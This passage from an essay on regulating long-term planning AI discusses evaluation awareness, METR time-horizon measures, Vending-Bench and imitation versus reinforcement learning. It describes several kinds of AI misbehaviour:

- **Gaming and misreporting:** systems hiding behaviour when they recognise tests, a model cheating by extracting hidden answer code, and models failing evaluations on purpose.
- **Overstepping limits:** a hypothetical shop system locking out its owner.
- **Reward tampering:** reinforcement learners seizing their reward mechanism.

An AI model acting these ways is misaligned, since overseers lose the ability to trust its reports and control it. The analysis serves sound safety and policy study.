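All these tests compare a system's behaviour in one artificial situation with its behaviour in another. A block puzzle or a choice between 17 and 20 cents doesn't look much like ordinary work, and a capable system might notice that it is being tested. This matters little if the inspector wants to know whether the system measures blocks carefully, but much more if the inspector wants to know whether it would pursue a goal that its owner would disapprove of.

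Evaluators can measure how often a model recognises a test by mixing records of tests with records of real use and having the model sort them. They also need to count how often it mistakes real use for a test, because a model that labels everything a test will identify every test correctly. The result shows how well the model can tell the two apart when asked. During ordinary work, it might not consider whether it is being tested, or it might reach a conclusion without writing it down.

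How often a system recognises tests affects how much an inspector can conclude from its clean record. In an invented example, a system would lock out its owner in 10% of real opportunities, but never when it recognises a test. The inspector gives it 100 opportunities in a mock shop.

| Share of tests recognised | Chance of a lockout per test | Chance of no lockouts in 100 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.003% |
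| 80% | 2% | 13% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 90% |

If the system never recognises a test, a clean record is strong evidence that it is less dangerous than this. At a recognition rate of 80%, the dangerous system still has about a one-in-eight chance of passing, and at 99% it will probably pass. More tests would help only if the system recognises each one independently. If it can recognise every mock shop by the same clue, a thousand tests provide little more evidence than one.

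## What do measures of task length show about planning?

An AI system that recognises a test can hide its goals, but it has to show its abilities to be useful. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, the *task time horizon*. This is the length of task that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes skilled people. In their results, the time horizon rises from seconds to hours within a few years, but it does not directly measure how far ahead AI systems plan.

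### How METR measures it

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who generally get the same instructions as the AI agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. If one engineer needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When a task has no usable timings, METR uses an expert's value instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that 29% of the task lengths come from experts in this way.

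METR then puts the model in a scaffold and runs it six times on each task. A program scores each run as a success or a failure, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

The next step is to fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, *p*, from the human time, *t*. In METR's original method, the curve is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. The number α reflects the model's general ability at these tasks, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which the curve crosses 50%.

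METR's original set of tasks gave Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points are enough to recover the slope. The logarithm of the odds is ln 4 at the shorter length and 0 at the longer one, so

$$\beta=\frac{\ln 4}{\log_2(289/27)}\approx\frac{1.39}{3.42}\approx 0.41$$

Each doubling of the task's length therefore multiplies the odds of success by about two-thirds. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than one of 4 hours 49 minutes, so the odds of success fall from 1 to 0.74, and the chance of success falls from 50% to 43%.

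The curve is less reliable far from the data. Extending it to a 99% chance of success gives a task length of about seven seconds. METR does not publish a 99% time horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

### The latest values

Both Opus 4.5 figures are out of date, and newer models have overtaken Opus 4.5. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set of tasks behind those figures from 170 to 228 and re-estimated 14 models (METR 2026). The first four rows of the table come from that release. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

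| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on the scoring | |

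*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein, who calls the measurement "extremely noisy". To measure a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and the best models now complete most of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those 31. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

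Cheating also complicated METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model it evaluated in June 2026. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. An evaluator could count such a run as a failure or a success, or leave it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranges from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treats the cheating, and that METR considers none of the values reliable.

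The growth rate also depends on the tasks and the period. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. On the enlarged task set, the doubling time was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 on five selected tasks, one of them based on a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, METR's next general update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand,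 but they fit the earlier trend.

Models did less well on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to the article, developers find it harder to use reinforcement learning where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That may matter for long-term planning, because the result of a plan for next year takes a long time to confirm.

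### Longer tasks without better planning

A system can complete longer tasks because it makes fewer mistakes, with no change in how it plans. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, by Sinha and colleagues (2025), builds on a simple model of this. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps, the system gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. The chance of success is then *pⁿ*, which equals one half when

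$$n=\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If the system is 99% reliable at each step, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its reliability to 99.9% increases that length tenfold, to 693 steps, but a test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point.

A system can complete longer tasks if it repairs its mistakes, just as it can if it makes fewer of them. If a system gets 99% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand does lasting damage, so it has about a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task, the same as a system that gets 99.9% of steps right and repairs nothing. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability, better adaptation to mistakes, better logical reasoning and more capable use of tools. Logical reasoning may well include some planning, but greater reliability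 and better adaptation to mistakes could let a system complete longer tasks without it.

Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning by supplying the plan. They gave language models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn they named the words to look up, and the model had to add the corresponding numbers to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, but larger models still kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, including smaller ones with perfect single-turn accuracy.

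The models' accuracy also fell as a run went on, partly because they made more mistakes once the conversation contained their earlier ones. This resembles the goal drift that Arike and colleagues saw when models continued the pattern already in the conversation. Earlier mistakes did not have this effect on models that reason before answering. So the steps are not fully independent, and the formula is only an approximation even for the simple task it describes best.

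This experiment shows that task length can vary greatly even when planning plays no part. It doesn't show that this explains the growth on METR's tasks, and METR's own data suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. If every minute of human working time carried the same risk of a fatal mistake, the success rate would fall with task length at a fixed half-life. Toby Ord (2025) considers this possibility in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* The table compares this constant-risk pattern with the fitted curve for Claude Opus 4.5 on the original tasks.

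| Length of task | Chance of success on METR's curve | Chance of success with a fixed half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 2 hours | 63% | 75% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% |

METR's curve is much flatter than a fixed half-life would predict. The model fails more of the short tasks, and its estimated chance of success on the long ones is far higher, though the last row lies beyond most of the data.

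The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to GPT-5's time horizon on the original set. In six runs of each task, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a fixed half-life, fewer than one task in ten would give the same result in all six runs. Whether GPT-5 succeeds therefore depends mostly on what the task requires, and less on luck. It might fail a task because it lacks a plan, but it might equally fail because it doesn't know a fact about some programming library.

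The time a task takes people is also an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steeply. A model whose time horizon rises from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both have improved tenfold on METR's chart. If longer tasks require more planning, the amount required does not grow in proportion to task length.

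### Whether a long task needs a long plan

METR tries to exclude tasks that are long only because they contain a lot of work. Its tasks are meant to be coherent units that are hard to split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By this standard, translating a novel would probably not count as a year-long task either if a program can do it page by page.

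METR's example of a genuine long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This need for memory is the best reason to connect the measure with planning, since a system that lost track of its purpose or its earlier discoveries would not get far. But debugging mostly requires remembering earlier work, and an engineer can often finish a long job by reading the latest error, recalling past attempts and thinking only a few steps ahead. Other long tasks do require foresight. For example, someone who designs a database badly in the first hour may have to rebuild everything in the tenth. A time horizon averages over both kinds of task, so two models could have the same time horizon even if only one of them is good at tasks that need foresight.

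*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, defines a task's horizon as the number of decisions the task requires. It separates this from two properties that people often confuse with it. The amount of text a model can take in at once is a property of the model, and whether information survives from one session to the next is a property of the whole system, including the scaffold. A model that can take in only a little text at once can still complete a very long task if its scaffold keeps good summaries. The survey reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold, so a time horizon measures the model and scaffold together.

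The time horizon is least useful for measuring how far into the future outcomes count towards the system's goal. Suppose a developer trains a model by reinforcement learning on one software task at a time and rewards it only for the result of that task. The model might learn to complete tasks that take a person 16 hours. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the episode might last four hours. If the model's only goal were this reward, its objective horizon would be at most four hours, and it would gain nothing by sacrificing one task for the next. Cohen's Boxed Myopic AI could in principle have a time horizon of a year on METR's scale even though nothing that happens after the door opens counts towards its goal.

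Conversely, a system can pursue delayed rewards but have no measurable time horizon because it cannot read the instructions for METR's tasks. OpenAI Five, for example, trained on rewards that came minutes after its actions. The same method could produce a stock-control system that gives up profit this month to earn profit next year. Neither system could read the instructions.

### Running a business for a long time

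A simulated business comes closer to the situation that worries regulators, because the system has to pursue one goal over a long simulated period. Backlund and Petersson (2025) designed *Vending-Bench* to test this. A language model runs a vending machine and has to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and cover a daily fee. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, according to *The Agent Board* (2026).

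Backlund and Petersson chose very simple parts for the job so that a failure would reflect a loss of coherence over time and not a lack of skill. They cite John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who speculated that long-term coherence is what language models still lack to work as digital colleagues. Chen and colleagues define coherence as acting, from step to step, on a single developing picture of the goal and the plan for reaching it.

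The models of early 2025 often lost money. The better ones made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that went wrong. In some, the model misread delivery schedules or forgot what it had ordered. In others, it fell into long digressions and rarely returned to the business. The failures did not clearly coincide with the model running out of room for earlier text, so a shortage of memory was probably not the main cause. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these results are no guide to what current models can do.

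The failures are still instructive because they have different causes. A model that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived may send a customer to an empty machine while still trying to make money. It is pursuing its goal with a mistaken picture of the world, much like the model that navigated mazes with an inaccurate internal map. A model that spends weeks writing complaints about a supplier has stopped acting on the goal, although the prompt still contains it. An inspector who saw only the final bank balance would treat both as poor long-term planners.

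A good result is no easier to interpret, because a simple rule can produce one. Suppose a vending machine holds enough drinks for ten days and deliveries take three. A rule that reorders when four days' stock remains will keep the machine stocked indefinitely and, with sensible prices, make a steady profit, without any planning more than four days ahead. To measure planning horizon, a benchmark of this kind would need decisions that pay off only much later, such as buying cheap sunscreen in March to sell in summer. The inspector would also have to block the summer sale in some runs to see whether the model still bought the sunscreen.

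Backlund and Petersson were also interested in vending machines because running one involves acquiring capital and managing resources. They point out that these abilities could serve harmful purposes as well as useful ones. This is a reason to watch how well models do such work, whether or not they do it by planning.

### A legal threshold or a warning sign

METR's measure captures only one of the five senses of planning horizon, the task time horizon, which concerns what a system can do. A law could still use it as a proxy, since a system that can do a month of skilled work by itself is better able to resist control than one that can do only ten minutes of it.

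Legislators can understand a threshold in hours more easily than one of 10^26 arithmetic operations. Evaluators can measure any model that can attempt the tasks, however its developer built or trained it, and they don't need access to the network's internals. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an ordinary developer interface in ten working days. The chart has already influenced the political debate, and Nguyen and Fithian write that it helped to mobilise support for slowing down AI development, including from Bengio.

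Time-horizon estimates are not yet stable enough to be the basis of a legal obligation. A law covering every model with a time horizon above three hours would have exempted GPT-5 based on METR's original tasks (2 hours 18 minutes) but covered it based on the enlarged set (3 hours 34 minutes). An eight-hour threshold would fall within the confidence intervals for both Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, whether the model exceeded a threshold anywhere between 12 and 270 hours would depend on how cheating was scored. A developer could also lower the result by submitting the model in a poor scaffold, and a capable model could fail on purpose.

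A regulator could fix some of this by prescribing one set of tasks, one scaffold and one rule for cheating, and by requiring a result well clear of the limit. That would make the answer repeatable, but the tasks would soon become too easy for new models, and it would still be unclear how far success on them carries over to the world outside. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about the prospects that alarm people. He relies on a list, published by METR, of ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task automatically, no task involves other agents, few require the system to economise on a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake. Running a shop differs on the last three counts, because it involves competitors, limited cash and suppliers who remember an unpaid bill.

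In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates from data OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI that models complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with 80% success. METR's 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is about four hours. The comparison is rough because the models differ and Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure himself. Part of the gap also arises because METR times people who are new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even so, the gap is too large for a regulator to treat hours on METR's tasks as hours of work in general.

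Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the usual standard, a 50% success rate, doesn't address reliability, which he regards as the main weakness of generative AI. Reliability matters a great deal to an employer, but how much it matters to a regulator depends on the danger. A system that can try to break into a thousand computers needs to succeed only once, but one that tries and fails to lock out its owner will probably not get a second chance.

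The most basic objection to the threshold is that it would sort systems by the wrong property, even with better tasks and stricter scoring. It would cover a model that completes very long tasks but has no goal beyond the current task, as well as a pure imitator of human engineers, which the 2024 proposal exempts. It would miss a narrow system that has a long-term goal but cannot write software. Task length is relevant only to the proposal's capability condition, where it could supplement the count of training operations.

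I think the measure is more useful as a warning sign than as a threshold for a ban, because errors matter less in a warning. If a new model's time horizon jumps from a day to a month, a regulator has good reason to ask how the developer trained it, over what period its rewards accumulate, and whether its early actions change when somebody blocks a later step. The regulator should give less weight to a short time horizon, because the model may have failed on purpose or may do better in another company's scaffold.

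## Can a system be classified by how it is built or trained?

A system can't recognise that it is being tested when an inspector only reads its code and training records, because it isn't running. Developers also write many of these documents before the system exists, so a regulator could act on them early. The documents might reveal possible signs of a long-term planning agent, such as a search procedure, a world model, training by reward over long episodes, or a scaffold that lets a model act repeatedly with tools and memory.

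### A search procedure in the code

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, is among the clearest examples of a planner. Its code contains the rules of chess, which serve as a perfect world model, and a search procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program runs hundreds of simulations. Each follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that a policy network rates highly, that have done well in earlier simulations, or that those simulations have rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, a value network estimates who will win, and the program uses that estimate to update its rating of every move on the line. After all the simulations, it plays the move it has explored most.

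An inspector could match this code to the 2024 definition almost line by line. The lines of play are plans, and the value estimates are expectations about where they lead. The search also makes AlphaZero a much stronger player. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a tournament between chess programs in which AlphaZero earned a rating of 2470 with 400 simulations per move and 1777 with its policy network alone. That gap means the version with search should score about 98% against the version without it.

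But a lot of harmless software also uses search. A car's navigation system has a world model (the map) and compares many routes before it recommends one. A rule based on search alone would cover navigation systems, so it would need a strict capability condition to exclude them.

### Reward over long episodes

OpenAI Five, which plays Dota 2, has no search procedure for an inspector to find. The evidence that it might be a long-term planning agent is in its training configuration, which gives weight to rewards several minutes away. For a system like this, an inspector would look up what earns reward, the discount factor and the episode length.

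These settings show what the developer selected for, which may differ from what the network learned. Results from Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that training over a long episode can produce an agent that plays well without looking far ahead. Krueger and colleagues found that the settings can also understate the horizon if an outer selection loop favours learners that act for later rewards.

### Scoring a scaffold from its code

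In a language model agent, planning might also come from the scaffold. *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can score a scaffold's autonomy by reading its code. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework, on five attributes. Each attribute has three levels, tied where possible to a setting in the code. For example, one setting determines whether the agent always asks a human for input, asks only when it is about to finish, or never asks.

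| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Applications at the highest level | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Runs any code it writes | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computation | Full access to the internet and the local machine | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of exchanges | No limit on exchanges | 3 | 0.67 |
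| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0 | 0.47 |

The agreement score is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. It was 0.64 across all the attributes, which is respectable for a first attempt. Agreement was lowest on what the agent can do, which is probably the attribute a regulator would care about most. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers write their own tools and combine several frameworks, so raters can't learn everything the agent can do from one setting. The low score may also be partly statistical, because this kind of score tends to fall when most cases belong in one category.

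The method is inexpensive and avoids the danger of running a risky agent to see what it does. Its weakness is that a developer can lower an agent's score without changing much. An agent with no limit on the number of exchanges scores at the highest level for orchestration, but any limit above one, even a million, puts it at the middle level. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and answer that it may depend on the actions.

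The scores measure how freely a system can act, but provide little information about planning. For example, a scaffold that had a model post the weather forecast every hour, without supervision or limit, could score high on most attributes. The scores leave out the goals an agent sets or pursues, because these depend partly on the model and don't appear in the scaffold's code.

A scaffold can still make a model without goals part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals and only estimates the probability of answers to questions. They warn that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out the answers, and feeding the results back in. The model itself would be unchanged, so an inspector who had already cleared it would need to reassess the whole system.

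### Imitators and reinforcement learners

Cohen exempts systems that purely imitate humans on a different basis, which is how a system changes as it improves. A reinforcement learner gets more reward as it improves, and he argues that a good enough one would do so by taking control of the reward. Improving an imitator instead makes it more like the people it imitates.

In the Center for AI Policy interview, he applies this to proposals for having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. If they are all reinforcement learners, the strongest could take control of the mechanism that assigns rewards and set every system's reward to the maximum. Its supervisors would then have no reason to object, and they could let this happen without conspiring, simply by doing nothing. A chain of systems that imitate humans, supervising one another, would be more like an ordinary organisation of people.

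The interviewer objected that predicting human text might require more than human ability. A model might need to know a great deal about 1946, for instance, to continue a news article from that year. Cohen agreed, but distinguished the ability inside a model from the ability its actions display. An imitator might make extraordinary calculations to work out what an average shopkeeper would do next, and then do only that. He conceded that a developer might be able to make the model use this hidden ability by retraining it towards another objective.

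Bengio and colleagues, who include Cohen, are less reassuring about imitation. People have goals, and some deceive others or seek power, so a model that imitates them may do the same. A language model learns from many kinds of writers, its prompt determines which kind of person it imitates, and nobody can check every possible prompt. If a prompt makes the shop system continue the story of a manager who is hiding losses from the owner, a faithful imitator will hide losses too.

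They also doubt that training a system to imitate people would limit it to human-level ability. Even if no single action is cleverer than a human's, a model trained on almost everyone's writing can combine knowledge that no single person has. It can also use search software, run much faster than a person, and work as millions of copies that exchange information far more quickly than people can.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Cohen's argument is about what an imitator would try to do, and it gives a decent reason to expect that the imitator's ambitions would be no worse than a human's. But a million fast copies with human ambitions could still be dangerous, and many people plan decades ahead. An exemption for imitators therefore makes more sense for a single copy with few tools than for many copies running a company.

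### How a chat model combines the two

Commercial chat models don't fit neatly on either side. Cohen calls them "a bit of a kind of unholy hybrid", because imitating human text gives them most of their strength, but developers then train them further by reward. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe the usual recipe. Training rewards the model and penalises it for moving away from the *base policy*, the purely predictive model it started as:

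$$\text{objective}=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{reward}]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{base}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{base})=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log_2\frac{\pi(\text{actions})}{\text{base}(\text{actions})}\right]$$

Here π is the new policy, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. The penalty is large when the new policy often does something the base policy would almost never do. One might hope this keeps the system close enough to an imitator to be safe.

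The paper argues that the hope fails for advanced agents. Suppose the shop system faces a situation that no shopkeeper in its data has met. The data don't rule out a shopkeeper locking out the owner here, so a careful imitator might give this a probability of one in a thousand. A reward maximiser that is certain to lock out the owner then gets a penalty of log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If real shopkeepers would never do it, a comparison with them would give an infinite penalty, but training compares the system only with the imitator.

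Once the system has behaved like a reward maximiser for a while, an ideal imitator predicts more of the same, so each further step adds little to the penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove that the total penalty for a nearly optimal policy stays below a limit that depends mainly on how complicated the reward function and the new situation are to describe. The limit doesn't grow with how long the agent acts. More training data raises it only extremely slowly, because simple events that have never happened before continue to occur.

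The proof concerns an ideal imitator that no computer could run exactly. In an experiment with a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, the researchers found that reinforcement learning exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviour. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that current systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. These findings are enough to doubt that a system is as safe as an imitator just because its training started with imitation.

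### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The balance between imitation and reward has changed considerably since then. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining computation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (February 2026) announced a programming model whose reinforcement learning had been scaled up 20-fold. Its post-training used more computation than the pretraining of its base model.

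*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Xiaomi, calls reinforcement learning the central training method for improving large models. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, averaging 110,000 to 150,000 tokens per attempt. The larger of the report's two models improved from 58.4 to 72.6 on a programming benchmark during reinforcement learning. The published objective has no explicit penalty for distance from the base policy, so an inspector can't assume that every developer still uses one.

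The amount of computation spent on training with reward is only a rough guide to how much the model learned from it. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, training on tasks at the limit of current systems' abilities could require over a million tokens per attempt, and each attempt provides at most one bit of information if the only feedback is success or failure. The article estimates that reinforcement learning yields roughly a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same computation. If so, most of what such a model knows would still come from imitation. But a few bits can be enough to change which of two familiar behaviours a model chooses, and a regulator may be concerned about that choice.

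The effects of imitation and reinforcement learning are also hard to separate after training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reproduces this training sequence in chess, where models first learn from human games and then improve through reinforcement learning. The second stage adjusts the same network as the first, so there is no separate imitating part for an inspector to approve.

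The length of the rewarded episodes and what earns the reward are more informative than whether a system was trained with reward at all. A rule that exempted systems trained only to imitate would now exempt few commercial products, and a rule that covered any use of reward would include even a chatbot rewarded only for politeness. At an assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, an attempt of 150,000 tokens takes 50 minutes, plus the time spent running tools. If a model optimized only for the reward from its current attempt, its objective horizon would be about that long. Training it on the yearly profit of simulated shops could give it a much longer objective horizon, even if the training used less computation.

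### Moving a search into a network

An inspector might find a planning component if the developer built one into the system. But developers can also use a search procedure to produce training data and then leave the procedure out of the finished product.

During training, AlphaZero's policy network learns to predict which moves the search will select. The network can then immediately produce a move that used to require hundreds of simulations, and the next search starts from better candidate moves. After training, the developer could remove the search and keep only the network, which plays worse without it but still reasonably well.

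Ruoss and colleagues did this on a much larger scale with a separate planner, Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. The resulting 15.3 billion estimates would have taken a single Stockfish process about 24 years. The researchers then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimate from the position and the move.

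The largest network had 270 million parameters. It estimates the chance of winning for each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's possible replies. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest several reasons for the gap, including that people resign lost games, while programs play on and exploit mistakes.

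Memorization can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that are not in the training data. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, about the same as AlphaZero with search (95.6%), although only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in training. Its teacher, Stockfish, solved 99.8% of the puzzles and had a tournament rating about 400 points higher.

A developer could treat the shop system the same way. A planner would simulate the rest of the year for millions of combinations of stock, prices and weather, and estimate the profit from each possible order. A network trained on those estimates could order sunscreen in March in a single step. If the law prohibited only planning software, the developer could delete the planner before an inspection and keep the network.

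### Whether the searchless network plans

The paper's title calls what the network does "amortized planning", meaning that the computation for planning was done in advance, during training. The paper also describes the resulting policy as one that "cannot explicitly plan ahead". Both descriptions are fair, because the network's skill comes from Stockfish's planning, but no step of the program that plays the game compares sequences of moves.

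The network's behaviour in winning positions supports the second description. The training data gave every position with a forced win a 100% chance of winning, however many moves the win would take. When several moves were winning, the network sometimes switched between winning approaches without finishing the game, and could end up with a draw or even a loss. It had no record of its earlier moves, so it couldn't stick to a plan. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed almost certain to win, so the system that played on Lichess still needed a planner occasionally.

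However, each of the network's estimates predicts how the game will end, which may be 40 moves away. The network picks a move because it predicts that the move will lead to a win. This is close to preferring what one expects to serve a goal, in the sense of the 2024 definition. The main thing missing is a plan longer than one move.

Researchers would therefore disagree about whether the network is a planning agent. Someone who takes Dennett's intentional stance would treat it as a planner, because assuming that it wants to win predicts its moves well. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the trained network is probably not even an agent, because it would keep playing the same way if the rules changed. An engineer would find no search procedure in the network's code, but its layers might conceivably carry out something like a search. Only a study of its internals could settle that.

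A regulator may care more about whether the network also copies the planner's dangerous choices. If the shop's planner gave high values to locking out the owner, a network that copied those values would tend to do the same. It would probably be no better at this than the planner. Ruoss and colleagues note that this kind of training needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to produce a student that significantly outperforms it. This resembles Cohen's case for systems that imitate humans, but here the network imitates a planner, so the limit is reassuring only to the extent that the planner is safe.

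The same thing can happen with language models. Xiaomi also released a small model distilled from MiMo-V2.6, meaning it was trained to reproduce the larger model's output. The small model learned by imitation, but the behavior it imitates came partly from reinforcement learning. An exemption for imitation learning would need to specify that the demonstrators are people.

### Six systems compared

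The table applies the criteria to six systems. It leaves out the help the searchless network gets from Stockfish in won positions, and it assumes that the reinforcement-trained language model was trained on long tasks.

| System | Search or world model in the code | Reward over long episodes | Scaffold with loop, memory and tools | Pure imitator of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-search player (AlphaZero) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
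| Model-free game player (OpenAI Five) | No | Yes | No | No |
| Searchless chess network | No | No | No | No, it imitates an engine |
| Purely pretrained language model | No | No | No | Yes |
| Language model trained by reinforcement | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same model in a scaffold | Only if the scaffold searches | Yes | Yes | No |

A law that applied only to systems with all of the first three features would cover none of these systems, except perhaps the last. If any one feature were enough, the law would cover four, including two that can only play games. The capability condition would have to exclude those two.

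The search criterion covers AlphaZero, which is harmless, but misses the language model that could run a business. The reward criterion does better, but it classifies the last two rows the same way, although only one of those systems can send an email or spend money. The scaffold criterion separates them. It would also cover a purely pretrained model in a scaffold, which Cohen might exempt and Bengio and colleagues might not. In practice, the last two rows may describe the same product at different times, because Xiaomi trained its models inside several scaffolds and anyone who obtains such a model can put it back into one.

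The searchless chess network has none of the features that would bring it under the rule, but it doesn't qualify for the exemption either. To cover a more capable system of this kind, a regulator would have to ask where the training data came from and treat a planner's answers differently from human ones. That would work for a dataset known to come from Stockfish, but it would be much harder for a language model trained on internet text, because some of that text may have come from other models trained by reinforcement learning.

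## Can a network trained without a planner learn to plan?

The searchless chess network learned from Stockfish, which is a planner. The puzzle game Sokoban is a cleaner test of whether planning can arise from training alone, because researchers have trained a network to play it well without building a planner into the program or having the network learn from one. Other researchers later examined the network's activations and found plans for moves it had not yet made.

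### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player moves around a small walled grid and has to push four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square behind it is free. The player can't pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. For example, a box pushed into a corner stays there for the rest of the game.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) gave their networks 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for pushing a box onto a target. They deducted 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 points for each step. Suppose two targets lie at the closed end of a corridor one square wide. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target earns a point immediately. To finish the level, the player must then push it off, losing a point, and on to the far target to make room for the second box. A greedy player, who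 considers only the next reward, would leave the first box where it was, and the second would get stuck behind it.

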